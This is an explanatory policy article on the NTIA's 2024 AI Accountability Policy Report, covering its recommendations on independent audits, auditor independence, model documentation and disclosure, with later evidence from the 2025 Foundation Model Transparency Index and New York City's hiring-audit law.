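# The NTIA AI Accountability Policy Report: independent evaluation and disclosure requirements

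## From voluntary commitments to the report, 2022 to March 2024

On 27 March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Department of Commerce, published the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman 2024). It made eight recommendations on how the federal government should hold companies to account for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build and use. Ellen P. Goodman was the principal author, and Alan Davidson, an Assistant Secretary of Commerce, headed the agency. According to the report, federal agencies should require "as needed" independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems, meaning assessments by a party outside the company that built or runs the system. Agencies might also have to require documentation and disclosure to make those evaluations possible.

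Until then, federal policy on private AI had depended mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation. The people NTIA consulted disagreed about how far the government should go beyond that.

### NTIA's role

NTIA had no power to impose its proposals. By law, it is the executive-branch agency mainly responsible for advising the President on telecommunications and information policy. It also helps manage the federal government's use of radio spectrum and runs broadband grant programmes, but none of these roles gives it authority over AI developers. A rule requiring companies to open their systems to outside auditors would have to come from a regulator that already had the power to make it, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, or Congress would have to give an agency that power. The recommendations therefore refer often to "existing and/or new authorities".

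### Voluntary measures and one reporting duty

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. This guidance set out five principles covering matters such as safety, discrimination and data privacy. Three months later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework gave organisations a process for mapping, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. It also described a trustworthy system as one that works reliably and safely, withstands attack, protects privacy and limits harmful bias. Under that description, people can also understand the system's outputs, and someone is accountable for what it does.

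Companies could ignore the framework, follow it in part, or drop it after a year without breaking any rule. NTIA described it in the Federal Register (2023) as a "voluntary process", and a US–EU roadmap that appears in the notes to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) describes it as "not a compliance mechanism".

In May 2023 the White House got leading AI developers to promise to let thousands of outside testers examine their models at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention. On 21 July seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a longer set of voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined on 12 September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's summary, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*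 (2023), lists security testing before deployment first. The companies also promised to share information on risks with one another and with the government, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and the results of adversarial tests. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, according to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

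President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order gives instructions to federal agencies. NIST, for example, had to write guidelines for testing AI systems. But in section 4.2, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model".

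A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many uses. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model (CNAS, 2023). Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), and it performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

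In practice, a computing threshold determined who had to report. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model's weights (the file of learned parameters), and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises federal documents, owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

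Goodman described the models covered by the order as more capable than any yet released, so the duty was aimed at the next generation. The order required developers to report, but not to bring in an outside evaluator or wait for approval before release. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

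### The request for comment

NTIA had opened its own inquiry six months before Biden signed the order. In a press release of 11 April 2023, NTIA (2023) said the inquiry aimed to make sure that AI systems "work as claimed – and without causing harm". NTIA published the formal request for comment two days later, with 34 questions and a deadline of 12 June.

Several of the questions concerned legal requirements. NTIA asked how accountability measures, "whether voluntary or mandatory", should vary with the risk of a technology, and who should calculate that risk. It asked whether higher-risk systems should be released with quality assurance certificates, and whether the lack of a federal AI law hindered accountability. It also asked whether accountability practices could have any real effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, and whether any regulation should focus on inputs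 to audits, such as documentation and testing, on access for auditors and researchers, or on requiring the accountability measures themselves.

NTIA pointed to existing laws that require audits. A New York City law requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. Before either law, in 2011, the Federal Reserve issued guidance that reducing the risk of a bank's models takes "critical analysis by objective, informed parties". These regimes lacked a common vocabulary. NTIA found that "assessment" often meant a company's internal review of its own system and "audit" an external review against accepted benchmarks, but that writers used both words loosely.

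NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role, and a few from public officials. Industry supplied roughly 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy groups 37% and research bodies 15%.

About 47% of the individuals who commented objected to companies training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. This was their biggest concern, but NTIA's recommendations hardly address it. NTIA left copyright to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which were already studying it. Individuals sent about seven times as many comments as institutions, yet the positions on audits and disclosure that Goodman discusses come mostly from institutions.

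### The split over compulsion

There was general support for the idea that obligations should rise with risk. The argument was over whether they should be obligations at all.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, carried out through NIST or by researchers with access to the system. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, wanted mandatory audits and considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. PwC, the accounting firm, proposed a lighter rule that would require a company to disclose publicly any outside assurance it had obtained, or to state that it had done no accountability work. A company could comply without ever commissioning an audit. PwC sells assurance services, so it would probably gain from the pressure on companies to obtain them.

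The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, preferred voluntary measures. The Business Roundtable wanted policymakers to "incentivize, support and recognize good faith efforts" by industry and to encourage self-assessment by internal teams. The Developers Alliance, a trade group for software developers, took the strongest position, arguing that accountability measures should be voluntary and that each company should judge its own risk.

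Industry commenters disagreed with one another, and some supported mandatory rules. BSA, a software trade association, supported mandatory impact assessments for both developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use), but wanted the companies to do the assessments themselves. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were the right tool for pre-deployment testing, tracing where content came from, and trust and safety, but it supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". A developer could then need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. The models OpenAI was selling in 2023 would presumably have fallen outside such a regime. Microsoft also supported licensing, with a new regulator to run it. Engine, which represents startups, objected that mandatory licensing would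 create a "regulatory moat" around companies already in the market.

Comments closed on 12 June 2023, before the July commitments and well before the executive order. OpenAI recommended voluntary commitments on testing about six weeks before it signed some. Commenters who thought voluntary commitments would be enough, and those who disagreed, did not yet have a record of how well companies kept them.

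Goodman wrote that "many" commenters insisted on mandatory mechanisms while "others" thought voluntary commitments would be enough, but gave no number for either group, so the comments can't be treated as a vote. NTIA took a position between the two. It wanted a mix of internal and independent evaluation and expected companies to do some of this voluntarily, but said legal requirements might also be necessary to hold them accountable for their choices.

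### The accountability chain and the eight recommendations

NTIA considers a company accountable if it can assure others that its system deserves their trust, and if it faces consequences when the system does not. Goodman described a chain that starts with information, including documentation, disclosures and access to the system. Evaluators use this information to carry out audits, red-teaming and other tests. Their findings then help determine the consequences, which can be liability in court, regulation or lost customers. Goodman called the information and the evaluations "accountability inputs".

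The links depend on each other, as in the case of a hiring tool. The developer records which population the training data came from, and an outside auditor uses that record to check whether the tool treats a particular employer's applicants fairly. A regulator can then act on the audit, as can a court hearing a rejected applicant's claim or another employer deciding whether to buy it. Without the developer's record, the auditor has much less to test against, and if nobody acts on the audit, the developer can disregard it. Goodman made the same point about transparency rules, arguing that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, because the effect of disclosure depends on liability law, regulation and customers' ability to use what they learn.

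Most of the recommendations concern the first two links. On liability, NTIA asked only that agencies work with outside parties on further recommendations. It sorted the eight recommendations into three groups. The last group is labeled "regulatory requirements", which is a little misleading because only two of its three recommendations, on independent evaluation and on contracting, would directly place duties on companies. The third is about the government's own capacity.

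| Group | Recommendation to the federal government | Direct duty on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors | No |
| Guidance | 2. Improve standard disclosures, for example through model cards (structured documents on a model's uses, test results and limits) | No |
| Guidance | 3. Recommend how liability rules should apply to AI, and supplement them where needed | No |
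| Support | 4. Invest in people and tools for evaluation, including datasets, computing power and access to systems | No |
| Support | 5. Fund research on testing, access tools and ways to trace the origin of content | No |
| Regulatory requirements | 6. Require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI, as needed | Yes |
| Regulatory requirements | 7. Strengthen capacity to handle AI risks across all sectors, possibly with registries of high-risk deployments, adverse incidents and audits | Not in itself |
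| Regulatory requirements | 8. Require sound AI governance from federal suppliers, contractors and grantees | Yes, for AI used under the contract or grant |

The sixth recommendation is worded more strongly in a fact sheet released the same day than in the full report. In the fact sheet, NTIA (2024) wrote that agencies "should require independent audits and regulatory inspections" of high-risk systems. The full report qualifies this with "as needed" and adds that evaluation or certification should be mandatory "in some circumstances".

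## The March 2024 proposal for independent evaluation of high-risk AI

### What agencies would have had to require

In recommendation 6, NTIA calls for independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", which leaves each agency to decide where to require them. Goodman wrote that some models and systems should be evaluated both before release and on an ongoing basis, as some sectors already require. A single test before release would miss a lot. A company that buys a model may remove or add a danger by fine-tuning it (training it further on its own data), and people use systems in ways the developer did not plan for. In a regulatory inspection, officials examine a system themselves instead of relying on an auditor's report.

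In the chapter on evaluations, Goodman recommended that audits "be required, regulatory authority permitting" for designated high-risk systems. In the recommendations chapter she was more cautious, writing that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible and that work was needed to bring in requirements "in some situations". The second passage explains the recommendation, so it is the better guide to what NTIA was proposing.

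Most of the press reported the stronger version of the proposal. Bloomberg Law's headline was *Commerce Department Calls for Sweeping Audits of AI Models* (2024), and Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reported a call for the government to require audits of systems that directly affect rights and safety. NTIA's head, Davidson, encouraged this reading by telling reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). He gave the example of systems that directly affect physical safety or health. Such a requirement would be firmer than "as needed" but would cover fewer systems. Davidson also said that a working audit system could take years to build, and that regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could add audits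 to their existing work. NTIA's proposal was closer to an instruction to each regulator to work out where audits belong than to a general mandate.

### Deciding what counts as high risk

NTIA considered a system high-risk if it could seriously harm people's rights or safety. Agencies were to judge this through "holistic assessments" of the setting where the system is used. A restaurant might use a language model to write menus while a hospital uses the same model to rank patients, and only the hospital's use would likely warrant an audit. Goodman conceded that it is difficult to designate a system as high-risk without a specific use in mind.

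NTIA drew its suggested way around this from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. In November 2023, OMB circulated draft rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB (2023) would have required agencies to follow minimum practices whenever they used "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" AI, and it listed categories presumed to have those effects. The safety-impacting list had more than ten entries, including the functioning of dams and emergency services, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The draft allowed exemptions depending on context.

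In its comments on the draft, Data & Society (2023), a research institute, argued that the list's presumptions would spare agencies a long risk assessment where the harms were already public knowledge, because OMB had in effect done the assessment for them. Goodman called the draft "a promising approach to creating risk buckets for AI systems generally". That goes further than OMB did, since both the draft and the final version applied only to federal agencies. A regulator would have had to write an equivalent list for private employers or banks before they faced anything similar.

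Lists of high-risk uses work well for a dam controller or a hiring tool but less well for foundation models, which have no single use. Some commenters wanted extra scrutiny for highly capable models regardless of use, and the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order worked that way. Recommendation 6 covers "model classes" as well as systems, so NTIA evidently meant to include such models. But NTIA set no capability threshold and made no list of its own, so the recommendation's scope depended on decisions that agencies had not yet made.

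### Checking claims and applying outside criteria

NTIA used "audit" only for evaluations by outsiders. An audit could check whether a system performs as the company claims, within the limits the company has stated, or measure the system against criteria that do not depend on those claims, such as whether its outputs unlawfully discriminate.

Checking claims is easier because the answer is more often a plain yes or no. The law also already provides remedies for false claims. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against sellers who claimed their phone apps could detect melanoma from pictures of moles. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, thought audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors were to be liable for false assurance. But a company that makes few claims has little to prove. A vendor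 that advertised its hiring tool only as fast could pass such an audit even if the tool rejected nearly every applicant over fifty.

Outside criteria would catch that tool, but someone has to set them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased. Standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions, and a technical standard may cover how to measure a risk but not how much risk is acceptable. Goodman concluded that the limits have to come from separate legal or regulatory requirements. She wanted every audit to at least be able to test the company's claims, and to apply substantive criteria regardless of those claims.

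### The audit questions applied to a hiring tool

NTIA grouped the questions for an audit under five headings: claims, acceptable risk, data quality, process controls and communication. In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain buys a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview only people who score above 70. The chain then brings in an outside auditor.

The vendor claims in its brochure that the scores predict who will do well in the job. The auditor checks this by comparing the scores of people the chain hired last year with their later performance reviews. The auditor also asks whether the tool suits the work, because the vendor designed it for office staff and the chain is hiring cashiers. NTIA's question covers a system's likely and actual uses as well as its intended one.

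For the question about risk, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 of the men and 210 of the women score above 70. Women then pass at 70% of the men's rate. The auditor can report that figure with confidence, but needs a benchmark from employment law or an agreed standard to determine whether it is acceptable. Without one, the auditor has to make a judgment and defend it.

The auditor next examines the data. If the vendor trained the tool on people hired by banks, most of them graduates, the scores may mean little for the supermarket's applicants, even if the vendor kept careful records. Under process controls, the auditor checks whether the two companies asked workers and applicants for their views, and whether they monitor the tool and fix new problems. NTIA also wanted an internal review by someone who had enough power to act on it and no direct part in developing or running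 the system.

The questions on communication cover whether the records are good enough to answer all the other questions, whether applicants learn in plain language that software scores them, whether anyone can explain a particular score, and whether the company contributes to a database of adverse incidents.

These tasks need different skills. A statistician with decent data could work out the pass rates in an afternoon, but finding out whether an internal reviewer has real power takes interviews and some knowledge of the company. Goodman described the list as "by no means exhaustive", and gave no pass mark for any heading and no rule for a system that does well on some and badly on others. An auditor therefore could not yet certify a system against the list, but it is a starting point for writing an audit standard.

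### Auditor independence and certification

Auditors are usually paid by the company they examine. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that AI providers may be reluctant to hire the most rigorous auditors. Goodman looked at two legal definitions of independence. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars conflicts of interest between large online platforms and their auditors, and takes account of other services the auditor sold the platform in the previous 12 months. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals such as Enron's, defines independence for financial auditors. Some commenters wanted to use that definition for AI auditors. Others replied that an auditor can meet a formal test and still be beholden to whoever pays.

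Certifying auditors might help. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, wanted AI auditors to have licences, ethical standards and peer review. Financial auditors are already regulated more strictly. A public board, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, registers their firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. Goodman listed an AI version of this board among the ideas drawn from the comments. In its recommendations, however, NTIA wrote only that the need for confidentiality, independence and expertise "may militate towards a certification process".

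NTIA was cautious partly because strict rules on independence and credentials reduce the number of people who can do audits, at least at first, and so may raise the price. Looser rules might produce more auditors but worse audits. NTIA called this a dilemma and did not settle it, but suggested that openness about an audit's goals and methods may be the most important check on its quality. It also wanted the government to be able to do evaluations itself, as a backstop.

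### Certification and licensing before release

NTIA was more tentative about requiring pre-release certification, in which an independent body confirms that a system has met set criteria. Roll Call reported that Davidson compared a voluntary scheme to Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products. A mandatory scheme amounts to licensing. Goodman thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system. She wrote only that the need for it deserved "additional consideration" for some high-risk systems and for sectors such as health care and finance. She argued that a little extra friction for companies would give accountability measures time to catch up with deployment.

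NTIA's main example was the FDA's review of medical devices, which sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, need no review before sale. Manufacturers must notify the agency before selling most Class II devices, and most Class III devices need its approval. Goodman thought advance notification could be instructive for AI systems of limited risk, though it might slow development or deter some companies. She wanted policymakers to consider review before release together with reporting afterwards for high-risk systems. The comparison is weakest for foundation models, because a device maker can tell the regulator what the device is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it.

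A 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further than the NTIA's proposal. It would have created a new agency to audit AI companies and license those developing high-risk systems.

### Objections and replies

The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, opposed any third-party audit requirement in employment for now because no mature, accepted standards existed for evaluating bias. Goodman agreed that the lack of standards was a barrier. International standards usually take about three years to go from proposal to publication, and access to the standards that commenters cited would cost more than $1,700. But she replied that auditors could start without consensus standards if they disclosed their methods, so that others could judge the work. This answer is reasonable for audits of a company's claims but less convincing for audits against outside criteria,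 where two auditors could publish different methods and reach opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool, and the employer could choose between them.

Databricks, a data and AI company, said the audit field was too immature to support mandatory audits. Anthropic noted that people with red-teaming skills mostly worked inside private AI labs. NTIA acknowledged a shortage and proposed federal support for training, datasets, computing power and prizes, along with more government hiring.

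The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, called the costs modest compared with those of developing a system. Both could be right, since a bill that is trivial for a company spending many millions on training a model is serious for a small startup. NTIA wanted to lower costs through shared, modular standards, the reuse of companies' internal checks, and compliance help from government or trade associations, but it did not estimate the savings.

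BSA's alternative was to require companies to carry out their own assessments, which would presumably be cheaper. Goodman acknowledged that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and benefited from better access to the system. But she objected that companies may judge themselves less strictly than outsiders would, and often keep the results private. BSA warned that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish the results.

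The worry about superficial audits came partly from Goodman, who in 2023 coined the term "audit-washing" with Julia Trehu for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued that regimes relying mainly on audits, especially audits by companies or their contractors, tend to strengthen the industry's leaders and undercut regulators. NTIA's safeguards were transparent and replicable methods, independent auditors and inspection by regulators. Inspection is probably the strongest of these because it does not depend on the auditor.

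NTIA responded less fully to the concern that licensing would protect established companies. The International Center for Law & Economics added that a licensing rule could delay even corrections to products already on sale. Goodman accepted the concern, writing that policymakers would have to balance proof before release against easy entry to the market, but did not say how to strike that balance.

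Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, rejected the whole approach the day NTIA published the report. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that US policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. By contrast, Protofect, a company that had commented to NTIA, argued that businesses have few reasons to pay for an outside audit unless the law or a customer demands one.

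### Whether a deadline would create the auditors

NTIA's main argument relied on that point about incentives. Goodman had admitted that there were too few auditors and standards to require audits everywhere, so requirements "may need delayed implementation". But she also argued that "forcing functions" would speed up the field's development. If a rule were due to take effect in three years, for example, companies would know they would need auditors, students would know there would be jobs, and standards bodies would have a deadline. If a government waited for enough auditors before requiring audits, it might wait a long time, because few people train for work that isn't in demand.

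Other fields offer some support for this. The US began to require audits of public companies after the stock market crash of 1929, and a large profession now does them. Audits of companies' environmental and social performance also developed quickly once investors demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reporting. But Goodman quoted a warning that certificates from these environmental and social audits can become "cheap talk" when nobody is sure what the auditor checked. In June 2023, the Mozilla Foundation saw only a limited number of organisations ready to do the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

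A legal requirement for audits creates demand for a document that will satisfy the regulator. If the regulator never reads it, companies have an incentive to choose the cheapest auditor, and the market can grow without audits getting better. For the requirement to improve audits, the regulator must not only set a deadline but also know which companies the rule covers and be able to tell a good audit from a bad one.

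### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City has tried something similar, though much narrower than NTIA's five headings. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must tell the public and applicants that they use such a tool, and applicants can ask for an alternative. The law was one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

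In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The review found enforcement "ineffective", with problems in how the department handled complaints and inaccurate checks on compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had found one. The sample is small and the breaches are unproven, but a few borderline cases would not easily explain so large a gap.

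According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post their audits. Applicants are then often unaware that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. A department that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers who ignore the law completely. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list limited proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

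Four years after New York City passed a mandate, its enforcement agency could not reliably tell who was complying, which counts against the simplest version of NTIA's argument. The Comptroller examined the city's enforcement, not the supply or skill of auditors, so the review does not show that mandates fail to produce enough skilled auditors. A city consumer agency is also very different from a specialist regulator like the FDA. But employers who can skip an audit unnoticed have little reason to pay for a good one, which removes the pressure that was meant to make the audit market mature. NTIA's proposed registries of high-risk systems and audits might have helped if companies had been required to register.

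### Access to the most capable models

An auditor can learn a lot about a hiring tool from its results alone, but the most capable foundation models are harder to examine from outside. NTIA's request for comment had distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders carry out without the company's help, from "white box" audits, which involve substantial access to the models and processes. A thorough evaluator may need the model, the software that runs it, its documentation, data and code, and information about how the company makes decisions. Commenters named lack of access as one of the main barriers to accountability.

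ARC, which commented on tests for dangerous capabilities, wanted auditors to be able to simulate what someone could do with a stolen copy of a model, including fine-tuning it. A model that refuses a dangerous request in the company's app might comply after a thief has retrained it, and a test through the app would not reveal this.

Access on this scale puts trade secrets, personal data and the model's security at risk. OpenMined, another commenter, proposed "structured transparency", in which auditors get answers to specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. NTIA included the idea among its ways of cutting costs. Goodman noted that red-teamers who have to sign nondisclosure agreements may be unable to tell the public what they found.

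GovAI, a research organisation, wanted the law to require outside audits of foundation models and their developers' governance, before and after deployment. It also told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit cutting-edge models. If such a law had taken effect immediately, every developer would have been competing for those few auditors.

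## The March 2024 proposals for disclosure and federal capacity

People other than auditors also need information about an AI system. Goodman described two ways outsiders can get it. A company can "push" information out by publishing a document or reporting to an agency, or outsiders can "pull" it from the system by getting access and running their own tests. NTIA wanted a mix of the two, partly required and partly voluntary. Because developers keep changing their systems, they would have to keep the documents up to date, and outsiders might need access more than once.

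### What companies would document, and for whom

Developers and deployers each lack information that the other has, and the people a system affects often know less than either. In the earlier example, the supermarket chain knows its applicants and the vendor knows its training data. Goodman gave the example of an image generator, whose developer can do little about deepfakes without hearing how others have adapted the product and what has gone wrong. She therefore wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects.

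The records would cover the system's purpose, training data, testing, known risks, safeguards and performance limits. Goodman thought keeping them could also make developers think more about problems such as discriminatory outputs. Commenters disagreed on how long companies should keep them. The law firm DLA Piper suggested three years after a system goes out of use, and a group of music trade bodies suggested at least seven. Goodman agreed that the records should outlast the system by some years but did not say how many.

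The public would get plain-language documents, while regulators might receive some information in confidence, for example about very large training runs. NTIA made access subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. The International Center for Law & Economics had warned that a transparency rule could expose trade secrets, and Mastercard worried that disclosure could help criminals evade fraud detection. Goodman acknowledged these tradeoffs but did not say how to settle them, which leaves companies a lot of room to claim that information is secret.

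### Access for researchers

How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. Comparing a lending system's inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether it discriminates. Testing how someone could misuse an advanced model can require much more access. ARC pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. Access can put trade secrets, security and personal data at risk, and Goodman also identified a risk to the researchers.

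Researchers may face legal claims for infringing copyright or breaking a website's terms of service, for instance by collecting data automatically. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* may have narrowed the federal hacking law in their favour, but Goodman noted that many still feared being sued. Several commenters proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for research done in good faith. Goodman thought the idea deserved thorough study, with input from both affected communities and those it would protect.

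An application programming interface (API) reduces the risk to companies by letting researchers query a model without holding a copy of it. GovAI suggested giving more trusted researchers a higher tier of access. Using personal data is harder to avoid, since a test for bias in lending may require the records of real applicants. Researchers can collect less of this data and obscure the sensitive parts before storing it.

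Goodman concluded that someone should vet researchers, monitor what they do and set rules on what they may share, but did not say which body should do this. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) wanted the government to mandate access. NTIA instead addressed access in its recommendations on guidance and support, which would not have given researchers a right to examine models.

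### Model cards and the case for a standard format

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their format covers a model's intended uses, unintended but predictable uses, performance for different groups of people, training and test data, and ethical caveats. A datasheet describes a dataset in a similar way. A system card covers a whole product, which may combine several models, and can show step by step how the product turns an input into a ranking or prediction.

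A "nutrition label" would summarize the most important facts so that buyers could compare AI systems as they do packaged food. Twilio, a software company, had already designed one. FedScoop reported that NTIA had called for such labels, but Goodman listed them with cards and datasheets as one possible format.

Many developers were already publishing model cards voluntarily, and often cited Mitchell's paper as their template. Goodman compared several of them. In the card for its first LLaMA model, Meta broke down the training data by source, including 67% from CCNet, a collection of web text, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, released in July 2023, Meta said only that it had used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products. OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 but withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware,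 training method and the make-up of its dataset. Google described PaLM 2's intended uses and limits but gave little detail about its training data. BigScience, a research project, published a short card for its BLOOMZ model along with a detailed list of data sources.

A customer could not have compared these models' training data, or known whether a missing detail was unknown or deliberately withheld. A standard form would help by making omissions visible, but standardization would not make the form readable. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley told NTIA that long cards were not serving users or affected communities. One commenter suggested publishing the same information at several levels of detail.

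Goodman also wanted people to be able to tell when an AI system had produced a picture or text. A developer can embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, but the watermark must survive attempts to remove it, and browsers and social media sites must agree on how to read it. It is also hard to get developers of open-source models to take part. NTIA mainly proposed more research.

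### What companies disclosed by 2025

The models in Goodman's comparison are no longer current, but researchers have since measured disclosure more systematically. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company satisfied. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

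The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports on their own flagship models. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
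|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own search for six |

The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because Wan and colleagues made the test harder in 2025. Fifty-five of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

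IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year, and OpenAI's fell 14. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, these two ranked highest in 2023 and lowest by 2025.

Companies were still leaving out the details that Goodman had found missing in 2023. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Many of these companies publish a model card or technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally omit such information. The 13 companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data.

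Companies were more willing to publish test results. Twelve of the 13 published results for their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much the test material overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot rule out that the training data included some of the answers.

Wan and colleagues suggested that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies treat computing power as a competitive secret. But IBM earned every point for data, computing and other development resources. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article by members of the index team for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argued that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's example is limited, because the company put the total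 cost of its model at about $10 million, and a developer that spends far more presumably has more to lose by describing its methods. The developers of the models that probably used the most computing power also disclosed the least about it.

### Where disclosure would have been compulsory

NTIA included standard public disclosures in its guidance recommendations. Agencies would work with outside parties to improve the disclosures, with NIST leading on best practice. Goodman wrote that this work could advance without legislation, although a law might speed it up. A developer that published no card would have broken no new rule. Given what cards still left out in 2025, guidance alone would probably have made them easier to compare without adding the facts companies most want to withhold.

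Recommendation 6, on independent evaluation, introduced the possibility of mandatory disclosure, since agencies "may need to require" documentation and disclosure to carry out evaluations. Goodman added that the government might need such rules in specific sectors and settings, beyond those it already had. For instance, a regulator might order the maker of a diagnostic tool to hand over test records that an auditor needs, without requiring the developer of a general chatbot to disclose anything new to the public.

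Earlier in the report, Goodman wrote more firmly that some information flow "should be required", but did not say which. Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI* notes that some agencies may also lack the legal authority to impose such requirements.

### Disclosure without consequences

Even a complete set of cards might change very little. Generally Intelligent, an AI company, warned NTIA that disclosure requirements without consequences can be a "decoy". The Cordell Institute, a research centre on law and medicine, called transparency rules and bias checks "AI half-measures" unless something stronger backs them up. Goodman, who had made disclosure only the first link in her accountability chain, largely agreed and cited work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of transparency. For example, a company can use disclosure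 to hide what matters, and people who learn of a problem may have no power to fix it.

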